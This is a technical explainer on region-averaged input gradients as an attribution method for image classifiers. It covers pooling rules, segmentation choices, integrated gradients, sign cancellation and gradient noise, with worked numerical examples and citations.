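# Averaging input gradients over image regions to explain a neural network's score

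## How a gradient map is turned into one number per region

Averaging input gradients over regions is a method for explaining the output of a neural network that works on images. The network takes a picture as a list of pixel values and computes one number, such as a score for the class "dog", a person's estimated age, or a safety rating for a street. The gradient gives the rate at which that number changes as each pixel value changes. The method averages these rates over each patch of the picture, such as the sky, a face, or a wheel, to give the patch a single score. People then interpret the highest-scoring patches as the parts of the picture the output depends on. This interpretation isn't guaranteed to be correct, and much of the research on the method is about when it is.

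The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* uses the example of Inception, a 22-layer classifier that scores pictures for 1,000 categories. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One photograph shows a fireboat, a vessel that fights fires from the water, with a spout of water and a bridge in view. The network correctly gives "fireboat" a score of 0.999961 out of 1, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether it came from the boat, the spout, the bridge or the surrounding water. Reading the network's learned coefficients doesn't help much either, because 22 layers of them combine nonlinearly.

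### From one image to a ranked list of regions

The procedure begins with the scalar score, meaning the single output number to explain. A network that predicts age has only one candidate. A classifier has two for each class: the logit, which is the raw class score, and the probability, which the softmax function computes from all the logits together. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit, because a class probability can rise merely through a fall in the scores of other classes. The derivative makes this plain. With $S_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $P_c$ for its probability,

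$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

so the gradient of the probability mixes in the gradients of every other class, and it shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches 1. Practice varies all the same. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs*, took their gradients from the softmax layer, and the fireboat example does too.

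Next come one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the image through the network and produces the score $f(x)$. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the score back through every layer to the pixels, and its result is the input gradient:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each pixel value $x_i$ has one such derivative. If it is positive, raising that value slightly raises the score, and its size shows how steeply the score changes. Nudging each value separately and dividing the change in score by the size of the nudge would give nearly the same numbers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes this method with an example in which nudging one pixel lowers a "cat" score from 96.5% to 96.4%. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this method would take 150,529 forward passes, including one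 for the unchanged image, while backpropagation computes all the derivatives in two passes.

Each pixel now has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, which must be reduced to one number. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. The fireboat example uses the sum of the three absolute values. A third option is to add the derivatives with their signs. For a pixel with derivatives of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the largest absolute value is 0.3, the sum of absolute values is 0.6, and the signed sum is zero. A signed sum of zero means that brightening all three channels by the same small amount would leave the score unchanged, though changing only the red would still affect it.

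The remaining steps are simple. An algorithm divides the image into segments, usually without consulting the network at all. The pixel values inside each segment then go into one number, a step called pooling. If $A_k$ is segment $k$, $|A_k|$ its number of pixels and $m_p$ the value at pixel $p$ after the colour step, the mean is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{p \in A_k} m_p$$

Other versions use the sum or the maximum. Hartley and colleagues summed absolute values, which worked best of the options they tried. The meaning of $R_k$ depends on whether the signs are kept and whether the result is divided by the region's area.

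Sorting the segments by $R_k$ gives the ranking, and the user typically sees the top few with the rest of the picture hidden. To explain a different class, one repeats the backward pass from that class's output and keeps the same segments. Hartley and colleagues did this for the classes "Bernese mountain dog" and "tabby" and picked out the top segment for each. They also extended the segments through time and scored pieces of short video clips the same way.

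### Other pixel maps that can go into the average

The pooling step can use any attribution map, that is, any assignment of one importance number to each pixel. Three alternatives to the plain gradient are common.

Gradient times input is the product $x_i g_i$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains it as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input went to zero. The colour of a zero pixel depends on the preprocessing. Many networks receive images with the average training image already subtracted, so a zero pixel is an average colour rather than black.

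Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through and turn a negative one into zero. The ordinary backward pass lets a signal through a ReLU only where the unit's forward input $a$ was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), added a second condition, that the backward signal $r$ arriving from above must be positive as well:

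$$r_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[a>0]\;\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{above}}>0]\;r_{\text{above}}$$

Guided backpropagation discards every signal that would have lowered the activation of the unit under study, which produces much cleaner maps. "Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net", which introduced the method, notes that these maps are not true gradients, so they don't show the rate of change of the score.

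Integrated gradients deal with saturation, the state in which a score has stopped responding to small changes in a feature it depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline image $x'$, often solid black, and move in a straight line from it to the real image, collecting gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

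These values add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference in score between the image and the baseline. This property is called completeness. If the segments cover the image without overlap, their signed sums add up to the same difference. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations instead of one. It also has a drawback, which Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate with a black camera. Against a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for the camera's black pixels, so they get zero attribution however much the score depends on them.

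Researchers usually compare regional gradients with four other methods. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a blank patch across the image and records the score at each position. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), greys out random sets of segments, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses the model's weights as the importance of each segment. *RISE* (2018) covers the image with many random masks and, according to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), gives each pixel the mean prediction over the masks that left it visible. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, adds them up, keeps the positive part, and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image.

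### Where the segments come from

Most studies use superpixels, which are small patches of adjacent, similar pixels. An algorithm, usually one of three, finds these patches without identifying what the picture shows.

SLIC describes each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position. It spreads cluster centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to whichever nearby centre is closest in this five-dimensional space, moves each centre to the mean of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps. A setting controls how much position counts relative to colour, and giving position more weight makes the segments more compact and regular.

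Quickshift works in the same kind of space but doesn't take the number of segments as a setting. It estimates the density of pixels around each pixel, links each pixel to its nearest neighbour of higher density, and cuts links that are too long. Each group of pixels that is still connected is a segment.

The algorithm of Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher treats the image as a graph whose edges connect neighbouring pixels, each edge weighted by how much its two pixels differ in colour. It goes through the edges from the smallest difference to the largest. At each edge, it merges the two regions the edge connects if the difference across the edge is no greater than the differences inside each region plus an allowance that shrinks as the region grows. The resulting regions can vary greatly in size. For example, an even sky may become one region of many thousand pixels, next to regions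 of a few dozen.

None of these algorithms recognizes objects. Segment Anything, a model that Meta released in 2023, was trained on a vast collection of object outlines. Given a point in the image, it returns a mask for whatever lies there, and a grid of points yields unlabeled masks for most of the things in the picture. One mask may cover the whole fireboat, which SLIC would cut into a dozen pieces. The masks can overlap and leave gaps, so before pooling, the user has to decide which segment gets a shared pixel and what to do with pixels that no mask covers. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses either superpixels or Segment Anything to divide images for a search-based method, which it applies to CLIP and other large recent models, including vision transformers.

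The choice of segmentation matters a good deal for LIME. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms and compared the rankings of regions between runs. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC, and 0.93 when the regions were boxes of text located by character-recognition software. Part of the difference may reflect the number of regions, since combining the same text boxes with a fine 30-by-10 grid gave only 0.62. Averaged gradients involve no random sampling, so they wouldn't vary between runs in this way. But the segmentation still determines which pixels share a number, so two analysts with the same network and the same gradient map can get different rankings if they segment the image differently.

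### Where the idea came from, and what regions buy

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a classifier's decision about a data point as the gradient of the class probability at that point. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the probability, and its size shows how strongly. They tested the method on iris flowers, handwritten digits and chemical compounds that might be toxic. Simonyan and colleagues later applied the idea to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures.

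They also combined the gradient map with colour segmentation for a different purpose, which was to find the object. They used pixels in the top 5% of the map as examples of foreground and pixels in the bottom 30% as examples of background, and a segmentation program then grew an outline of the whole object from these pixels. Scoring regions by pooling the pixel values inside them dates from 2019, when Hartley and colleagues introduced a method named XRAI. A later method, SWAG, averages gradients over superpixels.

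One reason to use regions is that people can't read pixel maps very well. Mucsányi and colleagues call saliency maps (plots of the size of the input gradient) very noisy, and hard to interpret beyond a coarse region of interest. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier argued more generally, in *Why Should I Trust You?*, that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if every weight is shown. Dividing the image into thirty regions replaces a hundred and fifty thousand derivatives with thirty numbers, which is a manageable amount to read.

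The other reason is cost. LIME also gives scores for regions, but its released code runs 1,000 altered copies of each image through the network by default, and in 2016 its inventors needed about ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction. Hartley and colleagues offered pooled gradients as a fast approximation to it. On a network for short video clips, their 2019 timings were 0.13 seconds for pooled guided backpropagation, against 1.0 second for LIME with only 50 altered copies. (Neither figure includes the segmentation.)

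However, comparing one backward pass with a thousand forward passes overstates how much computation the gradient saves. Hartley and colleagues judged their rankings comparable to LIME with roughly 50 to 75 samples, not 1,000, and the plain gradient was among the weaker maps they tried. On VGG16, a standard convolutional network of the time, it agreed with full LIME on the most important segment for 32% of images, compared with 44% for LIME with 50 samples. Their stated aim was to match LIME, which doesn't guarantee that a ranking is correct.

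### Three questions a user may be asking

Suppose the segment containing the water spout ranks highest for "fireboat". Someone who asks whether the score "depends on" the spout could mean three different things.

They might want to know how fast the score would change if the pixels of the spout became very slightly brighter or darker. The input gradient answers this exactly for that network and picture. Mucsányi and colleagues agree, but ask why anybody would want to know. It seems oddly artificial to them to ask why the network gave this score rather than the score for an almost identical picture.

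More likely the user wants to know what would happen without the spout. Removing it changes many pixels by a large amount at once, and the answer depends on what replaces them: black, grey, a blur, or a plausible stretch of harbour generated by another model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "absent" that users tend to confuse. One can overwrite the missing features with reference values regardless of the rest of the picture, or average over the values that would be likely given the rest of the picture. The two methods agree in general only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels never are.

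For a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ at every input. Setting a region to zero therefore lowers the score by exactly $\sum w_i x_i$ over that region, which is its summed gradient times input. The plain averaged gradient is a different number because it leaves out $x_i$. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the region is set to zero, and the gradient at the original image doesn't capture those changes.

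The user may instead want to know whether spouts of water tend to appear with fireboats in the world. The answer depends on the photographs and their labels, not on the network. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of cars and highways. A highway in the background may be strongly correlated with the label "car" in a dataset, even though it is no part of what makes something a car. One network trained on those pictures might rely heavily on the highway and another hardly at all. A high regional score for the highway is therefore evidence about one network's response, and a low score doesn't mean the correlation is absent from the data. Measuring that correlation requires many labelled pictures, so a derivative taken on a single photograph isn't enough.

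## What the average gradient of a region measures

A gradient predicts the effect of any small enough change to an image, whichever pixels change. If each pixel $p$ changes by $\delta_p$, the score changes by about

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\sum_p g_p\,\delta_p$$

Each way of pooling the gradients in a segment corresponds to a different pattern of small changes $\delta$. The resulting number is correct for that pattern, but the pattern may not be one of interest. For simplicity, we first consider greyscale images, which have one value per pixel.

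### Four pooling rules and the changes behind them

Suppose every pixel in segment $A_k$ becomes brighter by the same small amount $t$ and the rest of the image stays the same. The score then changes by about $t\sum_{p\in A_k} g_p$. So the signed sum is the rate at which the score changes as the region brightens uniformly.

The signed mean is that rate divided by the region's area. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, derive it by attaching one extra variable to each segment. They spread each unit of this variable evenly over the segment's $n$ pixels, so that each pixel rises by $1/n$. The derivative of the score with respect to that variable is the signed mean. A unit increase adds the same total brightness to a large segment as to a small one, so each pixel in the large segment brightens less.

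Now let each pixel move up or down independently, by at most a small step $\epsilon$. The pattern that raises the score most brightens every pixel with a positive gradient and darkens every pixel with a negative one:

$$\max_{|\delta_p|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{p\in A_k} g_p\,\delta_p=\epsilon\sum_{p\in A_k}|g_p|$$

No other pattern can produce a larger first-order change in the score, because no single term can exceed $\epsilon|g_p|$. The largest first-order change from altering each pixel in the region by at most $\epsilon$ is therefore $\epsilon$ times the sum of absolute gradients. Someone trying to shift the score without visibly changing the picture would use this pattern.

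Dividing by area again gives the mean absolute gradient. If a single pixel, chosen at random from the segment, changes by a small amount $\epsilon$, the average size of the change in the score is $\epsilon$ times this mean.

These differences can completely reorder a ranking. In an example with three segments, A has four pixels with gradients +0.4, −0.4, +0.4 and −0.4, B has four pixels, each with a gradient of 0.1, and C has a hundred pixels, each with a gradient of 0.02.

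| Pooling rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | B, C, A |
| Mean absolute gradient | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | A, B, C |
| Signed sum | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | C, B, A |
| Absolute sum | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | C, A, B |

The network, the image and the gradients are the same in every row. C ranks first by signed sum because brightening its hundred pixels, each with a weak effect, raises the score more in total than brightening four pixels with stronger effects. B ranks first by signed mean because a fixed amount of brightness, spread evenly over a region, raises the score most in B. A ranks first by mean absolute gradient because its pixels have the largest individual effects, but last on both signed measures because brightening them all equally leaves the score unchanged. A is close behind C by absolute sum because changing four pixels in A, each in the direction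 that raises the score, has almost as much effect as changing a hundred in C.

Pooling by the largest absolute gradient in the segment gives the effect of putting the whole change on the most sensitive pixel, and here it ranks A, B, C. Another option is to measure how much the score would typically change if every pixel received its own small random nudge. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) notes that a small random change to one input produces a variance in the output proportional to the squared gradient. For independent nudges the variances add, so the typical change in the score is proportional to the square root of the summed squared gradients. This square root is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for both B and C, a tie that appears in none of the four rows above.

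None of these quantities predicts how the score changes when the region is removed, because that also depends on how much each pixel's value changes. The signed sum, multiplied by the size of the change, predicts the effect only when every pixel changes by the same small amount. Replacing a stretch of clear sky with a flat grey patch nearly meets this condition, but replacing a spout of water does not, because bright drops darken and dark gaps brighten.

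### A score that depends only on contrast

The simplest contrast detector subtracts one pixel from another:

$$f(x)=x_1-x_2$$

Suppose a score is the difference between two pixels, so its gradients are +1 and −1. If these two pixels make up a segment, the segment's signed mean gradient is zero, although the score depends on nothing else in the image. The zero is correct, because brightening both pixels equally leaves their difference unchanged. But a user would be wrong to conclude from it that the network ignores the region. The segment's mean absolute gradient is 1.

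The case matters because filters that respond to edges do this same subtraction on a larger scale. A typical edge filter covers a small window, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and the weights add up to zero. Let $w$ be the filter's weights and $r_q$ the derivative of the score with respect to the filter's output at position $q$. The chain rule gives the region's signed sum as

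$$\sum_{p\in A_k} g_p=\sum_q r_q\sum_{p\in A_k} w_{p-q}$$

The inner sum is zero when the filter's window lies wholly inside the segment, because it runs over all the weights, and it is empty when the window lies wholly outside. Only the windows that straddle the segment's border remain. For a segment of 30 by 30 pixels and a filter of 3 by 3, 1,024 window positions touch the segment and 784 of them cancel exactly, however strongly the score depends on them. If a network recognised a leopard purely through edge filters responding to its spots, the signed average over a patch of fur would not reflect the spots inside the patch.

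The cancellation is only partial in most real networks, because they also have first-layer filters that respond to colour or brightness, and the weights of those filters don't add up to zero. The same algebra applies to vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and first take weighted sums of the pixels in each patch. A sum whose weights add up to zero contributes nothing to the signed average over a segment made up of whole patches.

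Signed averaging keeps the part of the gradient that is constant across the segment and discards the rest. This requires assuming that pixels in one superpixel have the same effect on the output. Gong and colleagues state this assumption openly and consider it reasonable because such pixels usually belong to the same object. But pixels in the same object can still change the score in opposite directions, and in textured objects they often will.

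### When to drop the signs

An analyst who wants unsigned scores can take absolute values before averaging or after it. The results obey

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_p g_p\right|\le\frac{1}{n}\sum_p|g_p|$$

and they are equal only when no two gradients in the segment have opposite signs. Dividing the left side by the right gives a handy measure of agreement within the segment. It is 0 for A and 1 for both B and C.

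Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average first and take the absolute value afterwards, in a method for summarising many images. They do so deliberately. Opposing signals cancel, so segments whose pixels agree on a direction rank above segments with mixed, noisy signs. That is a sensible policy if mixed signs are noise. The trouble is that nothing in the four numbers of segment A shows whether they are noise or a stripe detector doing its job. (How much of a real gradient map is noise is the subject of the next section.)

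An experiment by Myana and colleagues bears on this choice. Their attribution method, like integrated gradients, uses gradients from many steps between a baseline and the image. At each step it weights the pixels by a function of their squared gradients, which drops the gradient's sign. They also built a variant that restores the sign, so that a pixel's contributions tend to cancel if its gradient keeps changing sign along the way. On all six networks tested, three convolutional and three vision transformers, the signed maps overlapped better with the outline of the labelled object. On ResNet101 the overlap score rose from 0.16 to 0.25. However, the signed maps were worse on all six networks at finding pixels that affect the score. In a test that restored pixels in order of importance and tracked the network's confidence, the signed variant scored 0.31 on ResNet101, compared with 0.49 for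 the original method, and 0.41 on the transformer ViT-Base, compared with 0.69.

They attribute this to gradients on the object, which tend to keep their direction along the path, while those on the background alternate. Cancellation therefore removes the background from the map, including pixels that the network demonstrably responds to. This is only indirect evidence about regions, because the signs cancelled between steps at a single pixel, not between neighbouring pixels. Still, it suggests that a map looking more like the object is not a good reason to choose signed pooling.

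A third option is to set negative values to zero before pooling. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) does this with attributions for image-text similarity, then sums them over each object. This worked better there than normalisations that kept the negative values, but the goal was to predict where people look, not to identify what the model depends on. For the contrast detector, this rule gives all the credit to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$.

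### Colour channels and pixel scales

In a colour image, derivatives can cancel within a single pixel before any averaging over the region. Suppose every pixel in a segment has the derivatives from the earlier example, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. If the analyst sums these across channels before taking absolute values, each pixel's sum is zero, and so is the region's score. The "mean absolute gradient" calculated this way is the mean absolute response to grey light, which changes all three channels equally.

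The right number is the sum of absolute values, 0.6 per pixel, if all three channels may change freely, and the largest absolute value, 0.3, if each pixel may change in only one channel. A paper that reports "average gradient per region" should also say how it reduced the three channels to one number, because that choice can determine whether the region scores 0.6 or 0.

The scale of the pixel values also enters. Most networks receive normalised inputs $z=(x-\mu)/\sigma$, and the chain rule gives

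$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}$$

The size of a region's average gradient depends on the units of the pixel values, so a raw score such as 0.02 can't be interpreted without knowing them. A common recipe for ImageNet networks puts pixel values between 0 and 1, then divides by about 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Gradients with respect to the 0-to-1 values are roughly 4.4 times larger than those with respect to the normalised values, and 255 times larger than those with respect to values from 0 to 255. Within one image, the choice of units hardly affects the ranking of regions, because the three divisors are nearly equal. It changes how much each channel counts when the divisors differ a lot, as they might for satellite images with an infrared band.

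If the model subtracts each image's average brightness, brightening every pixel by the same amount does not change the score. When the analyst differentiates through that subtraction, the gradients over the whole image therefore sum to zero. If one segment has a positive sum, the rest of the image must have an equally large negative sum, whatever the image shows.

Dividing a region's average by the overall average for the image removes the dependence on a common scale. *Feature salience (2026)* does this for watermarked pictures. It sums the absolute importances over the three channels in the watermarked area, divides by the number of pixels there, and then divides the result by the same average for the full image. A value of 2 means that watermark pixels have, on average, twice the importance of the average pixel in the image. If A, B and C made up a complete image of 108 pixels, they would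 score 10.8, 2.7 and 0.54. These scores rank the regions in the same order as the mean absolute gradient, but they can also be compared with scores from another image or network.

### Large regions and small ones

Sums favour large regions. Segment C leads on both sums because it has a hundred pixels. If a finer setting of the segmentation algorithm split C into 25 pieces of four pixels, each piece would have a sum of 0.08, well below B's 0.4, even though the network had not changed. When an algorithm leaves an even sky whole and breaks a boat into fragments, ranking by sums favours the sky.

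Means don't have that problem, since the pieces of C all keep a mean of 0.02. But if the segment around B grows by 96 pixels that have no influence on the score, its sum stays at 0.4 while its mean drops from 0.1 to 0.004. C then ranks above B, even though the score depends on B's four original pixels exactly as before. Means thus favour small segments that fit tightly around whatever the network responds to. A tiny segment can also rank first because of a few extreme pixels, which would be diluted in a larger one.

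Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *DocXEval* when comparing words with patches of a scanned page. Their models represent each word fragment by 768 numbers, and a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels also has 768 values, so a one-fragment word and a patch both keep their summed scores. They divide the sum for a three-fragment word by three. The result is the group's mean multiplied by a constant that is the same for every group in the document. Saifullah and colleagues say they do this to stop large groups from gaining importance just because they contain more values.

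Which correction is right depends on the intended use. Somebody deciding which part of a picture to inspect first probably wants influence per unit of area. Somebody asking how much of the response to a general brightening comes from the sky wants the sum, and the sky's size is then a legitimate part of the answer. (Removal tests that compare sums with means come later.)

### Where the boundary falls

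Superpixel algorithms separate regions by colour, so they tend to put boundaries where edge filters respond. In the earlier example, $f(x)=x_1-x_2$, if $x_1$ lies on a bright sky and $x_2$ is next to it on a dark boat, a boundary between them puts the gradient of +1 in the sky segment and the gradient of −1 in the boat segment. A signed ranking then puts the sky at the top and the boat at the bottom, although the score depends equally on both. Ranking by absolute means puts the boat first if it is the smaller segment. If the boundary shifts by one pixel so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ fall in the same segment, that segment has a signed mean of zero and the other has no gradient.

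Several groups deal with this by making the segments slightly bigger. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) widens each segment by 5 pixels, on the grounds that the attributions on either side of a thin edge often belong together. Hinns and Martens pad theirs by 2 pixels because they noticed that saliency maps tend to peak at the edges of segments. The gaze study adds a margin of one patch around each object.

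Padding works well with absolute values, because both sides of an edge then count for both segments. It works badly with signed averages of plain gradients, because the sky and the boat then each contain the pair +1 and −1, which cancel, so both score zero. Padding also dilutes small segments. A 10-by-10-pixel square widened by 5 pixels on every side becomes 20 by 20, so three quarters of the pixels in its average come from outside the original segment.

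When a segment covers two objects, neither its signed mean gradient nor its mean absolute gradient shows on its own that the segment mixes evidence in both directions. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) point out in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that regular grids and SLIC superpixels can break up coherent objects or merge unrelated regions. Suppose a segment covers equal parts of a cat and a dog, the score is the probability of "cat", and the gradient is +0.1 on the cat and −0.1 on the dog. The signed mean is zero, the same as for a blank wall, and the mean absolute gradient is 0.1, the same as for a segment that is all cat.

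Smaller segments reduce the mixing. In Gong and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, very large superpixels made the maps less stable and less faithful, while 1,000 to 2,000 segments per image worked well. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each of those segments covers about 25 to 50 pixels, much less than most people would call a region.

### Why sums of integrated gradients are different

Summing plain gradients over a region gives a rate, in score per unit of brightness, whereas summing integrated gradients gives, by completeness, the region's share of the difference in score between the image and the baseline. In the contrast detector example, suppose the sky pixel is 0.9 and the boat pixel is 0.2, so the score is 0.7. If both pixels are in one segment, their plain gradients sum to zero. Their integrated gradients from a black baseline are +0.9 and −0.2, which sum to 0.7, the entire score.

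If a boundary separates the two pixels, a black baseline gives +0.9 for the sky and −0.2 for the boat. The boat's value is negative because a black boat would give even more contrast. A white baseline gives −0.1 for the sky and +0.8 for the boat, so now only the boat's value is positive. Both pairs add up to 0.7 here because black and white images both score zero, but the division between regions depends on the baseline.

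XRAI, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses both black and white baselines. They reason that a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1, so every pixel has an equal chance to contribute. Averaging the two maps with their signs gives 0.4 for the sky and 0.3 for the boat, which seems fair, but it doesn't guarantee pixels an equal chance. For a linear score, the signed average is $(x_i-\tfrac12)\,w_i$, the same as using a mid-grey baseline, so a mid-grey pixel gets zero however large its weight. In a deep network, the gradients differ along the two paths, so the cancellation needn't be exact.

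The case for summing attributions over regions is stronger. Kapishnikov and colleagues built artificial scoring functions of two pixels, with a sharp peak at one point, where both pixels matter equally, and random lower values elsewhere. Integrated gradients sometimes attributed nothing to one of the pixels, but the two attributions always summed to the full difference in score. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, some pixels had positive attributions for "cat" and others negative, but the total was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

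XRAI ranks its regions by gain per unit of area, which is a signed mean of integrated gradients. It segments the image six times at different scales, discards segments under 20 pixels, and repeatedly adds the segment with the highest gain to the selection. These segments overlap heavily, so adding up their totals would count many pixels several times. Even without overlap, totals divided by area would not add up to the difference in score. For this reason, Saifullah and colleagues tested completeness on the raw attributions, before any grouping.

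Completeness fixes the total over all regions, but it doesn't guarantee that a region's share equals the drop in score when that region is removed. For example, suppose the score is $x_1x_2$, each pixel is its own segment, and both pixels equal 1. With a black baseline, each segment gets 0.5, but blacking out either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, which is twice its share.

The derivative for a group of pixels changing together is always the sum of their separate derivatives, so if every pixel in a region has a plain gradient of zero, every pooling rule returns zero. Zhou and colleagues describe how such a region can still matter. A convolutional filter's output may stay about the same when any single pixel changes, as long as its neighbours are still there, but drop sharply when the whole group is removed.

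## Where gradient noise comes from and how much averaging removes

The input gradient of a photograph, displayed as an image, usually looks like television static with a faint trace of the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show such a map for a network's "gazelle" score and judge that it only roughly matches the regions a person would pick out. People call this static "noise", and a common argument for averaging over regions is that it removes the noise.

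The gradient of a trained network is not random. Backpropagation computes each derivative exactly, apart from rounding, and a second run on the same image gives the same map. Noise must therefore mean a difference from some reference, such as the gradient at a slightly different image, the gradient of another network trained on the same data, or the smooth map a person expected.

The noise may also be informative. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) lists an earlier hypothesis that the scattered pixels really are crucial to the network's decision, so the map is accurate. This must be right in a narrow sense, because each value is the true rate of change of the score for its pixel. It is an open question whether we can learn anything from those rates about the effect of changes large enough to see.

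### Gradients that jump between nearby images

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the score is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. When a change to the image switches a ReLU, the gradient jumps. For example, two ReLUs can compute the score $f(x)=|x-0.5|$ for a single pixel. The gradient is −1 at $x=0.49$ and +1 at $x=0.51$, although the score is 0.01 at both points and the two greys look nearly identical.

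Deep networks have a huge number of these jumps. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that as ordinary feedforward ReLU networks get deeper, their gradients increasingly resemble white noise, in which the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at the next. The correlation between gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth. This effect is much weaker in residual networks such as ResNet50, which add each block's input to its output.

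Their result concerns how the gradient changes from one input to another. It doesn't show that neighbouring pixels in one image have unrelated gradients, which regional averaging needs. When a 3-by-3 filter in the first layer switches on, the gradients of nine pixels jump together. In a signed mean, these jumps cancel if the filter's weights sum to zero, but add up if the weights are all positive, as in a brightness filter.

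### Background that passes through the ReLUs

Kim and colleagues propose that the noise comes instead from ReLUs, which pass on any positive input, whether or not the feature behind it matters for the class. For example, grass behind a gazelle may weakly activate a few units, and the backward pass then carries some signal back to the grass. Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, blocks the weaker signals with a threshold at each layer of the backward pass, then multiplies the result by the input.

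*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) traces a bias in these maps to the multiplication by the input. As with gradient times input, pixels whose value is zero always receive zero importance, whatever colour zero represents. The paper proposes leaving out the multiplication and keeping the thresholds.

Even with that fix, the map isn't a true gradient, and neither is the map from guided backpropagation. Calling the grass irrelevant is also questionable, because if the gradient there isn't zero, the score responds to the grass at least slightly. A threshold removes small responses whether or not they add up to a large one over a wide lawn.

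### Grid patterns from pooling and striding

Some of the noise comes from the architecture. Many convolutional networks shrink their feature maps with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. On the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest value. If a gradient of 1 arrives at a 2-by-2 window, the four positions receive 1, 0, 0 and 0. Average pooling would give each of them 0.25. Across the whole map, max pooling produces a fine pattern of spikes and gaps in the gradient.

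Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this pattern by splitting gradient maps into coarse and fine spatial frequencies. In a ResNet50, the share of fine detail jumped at each max-pooling step as the gradient passed back to the pixels. An untrained ResNet50 had much the same profile, so training isn't the cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the fine detail. In VGG16, moving the pooling window one position at a time instead of two or four also reduced it.

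They then tested whether the fine detail carries any information. They removed it from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the network's output would change under small perturbations. The prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient, and well below the error from a gradient of zeros or one with its pixels shuffled. They concluded that the fine detail can be treated as noise. This holds for the perturbations they used, but it can't hold for all small perturbations. The full gradient gives the exact first-order change in output for any of them, while a filtered gradient will miss the effect of adding a faint checkerboard to the image.

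Their method, FORGrad, keeps only the coarse frequencies. For each network and attribution method, they chose the cut-off with the best faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet images, and they evaluated it on other images. The faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance, the deletion test removes them from the original image in the same order, and each averages the class probability along the way. On ResNet50, filtering raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28 and SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37. RISE scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.89 seconds for the filtered gradient.

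Regional averaging also removes fine detail, and it works well on the spikes that max-pooling creates in the gradient. In a window of four inputs, max-pooling might give gradients of 1, 0, 0, 0 where average pooling gives four values of 0.25, and the sums are equal. If the pooling layer came directly after the pixels, any segment made up of whole windows would therefore have exactly the same signed mean with either kind of pooling. In real networks, there are convolutions between the pixels and the pooling layers, so the match is no longer exact.

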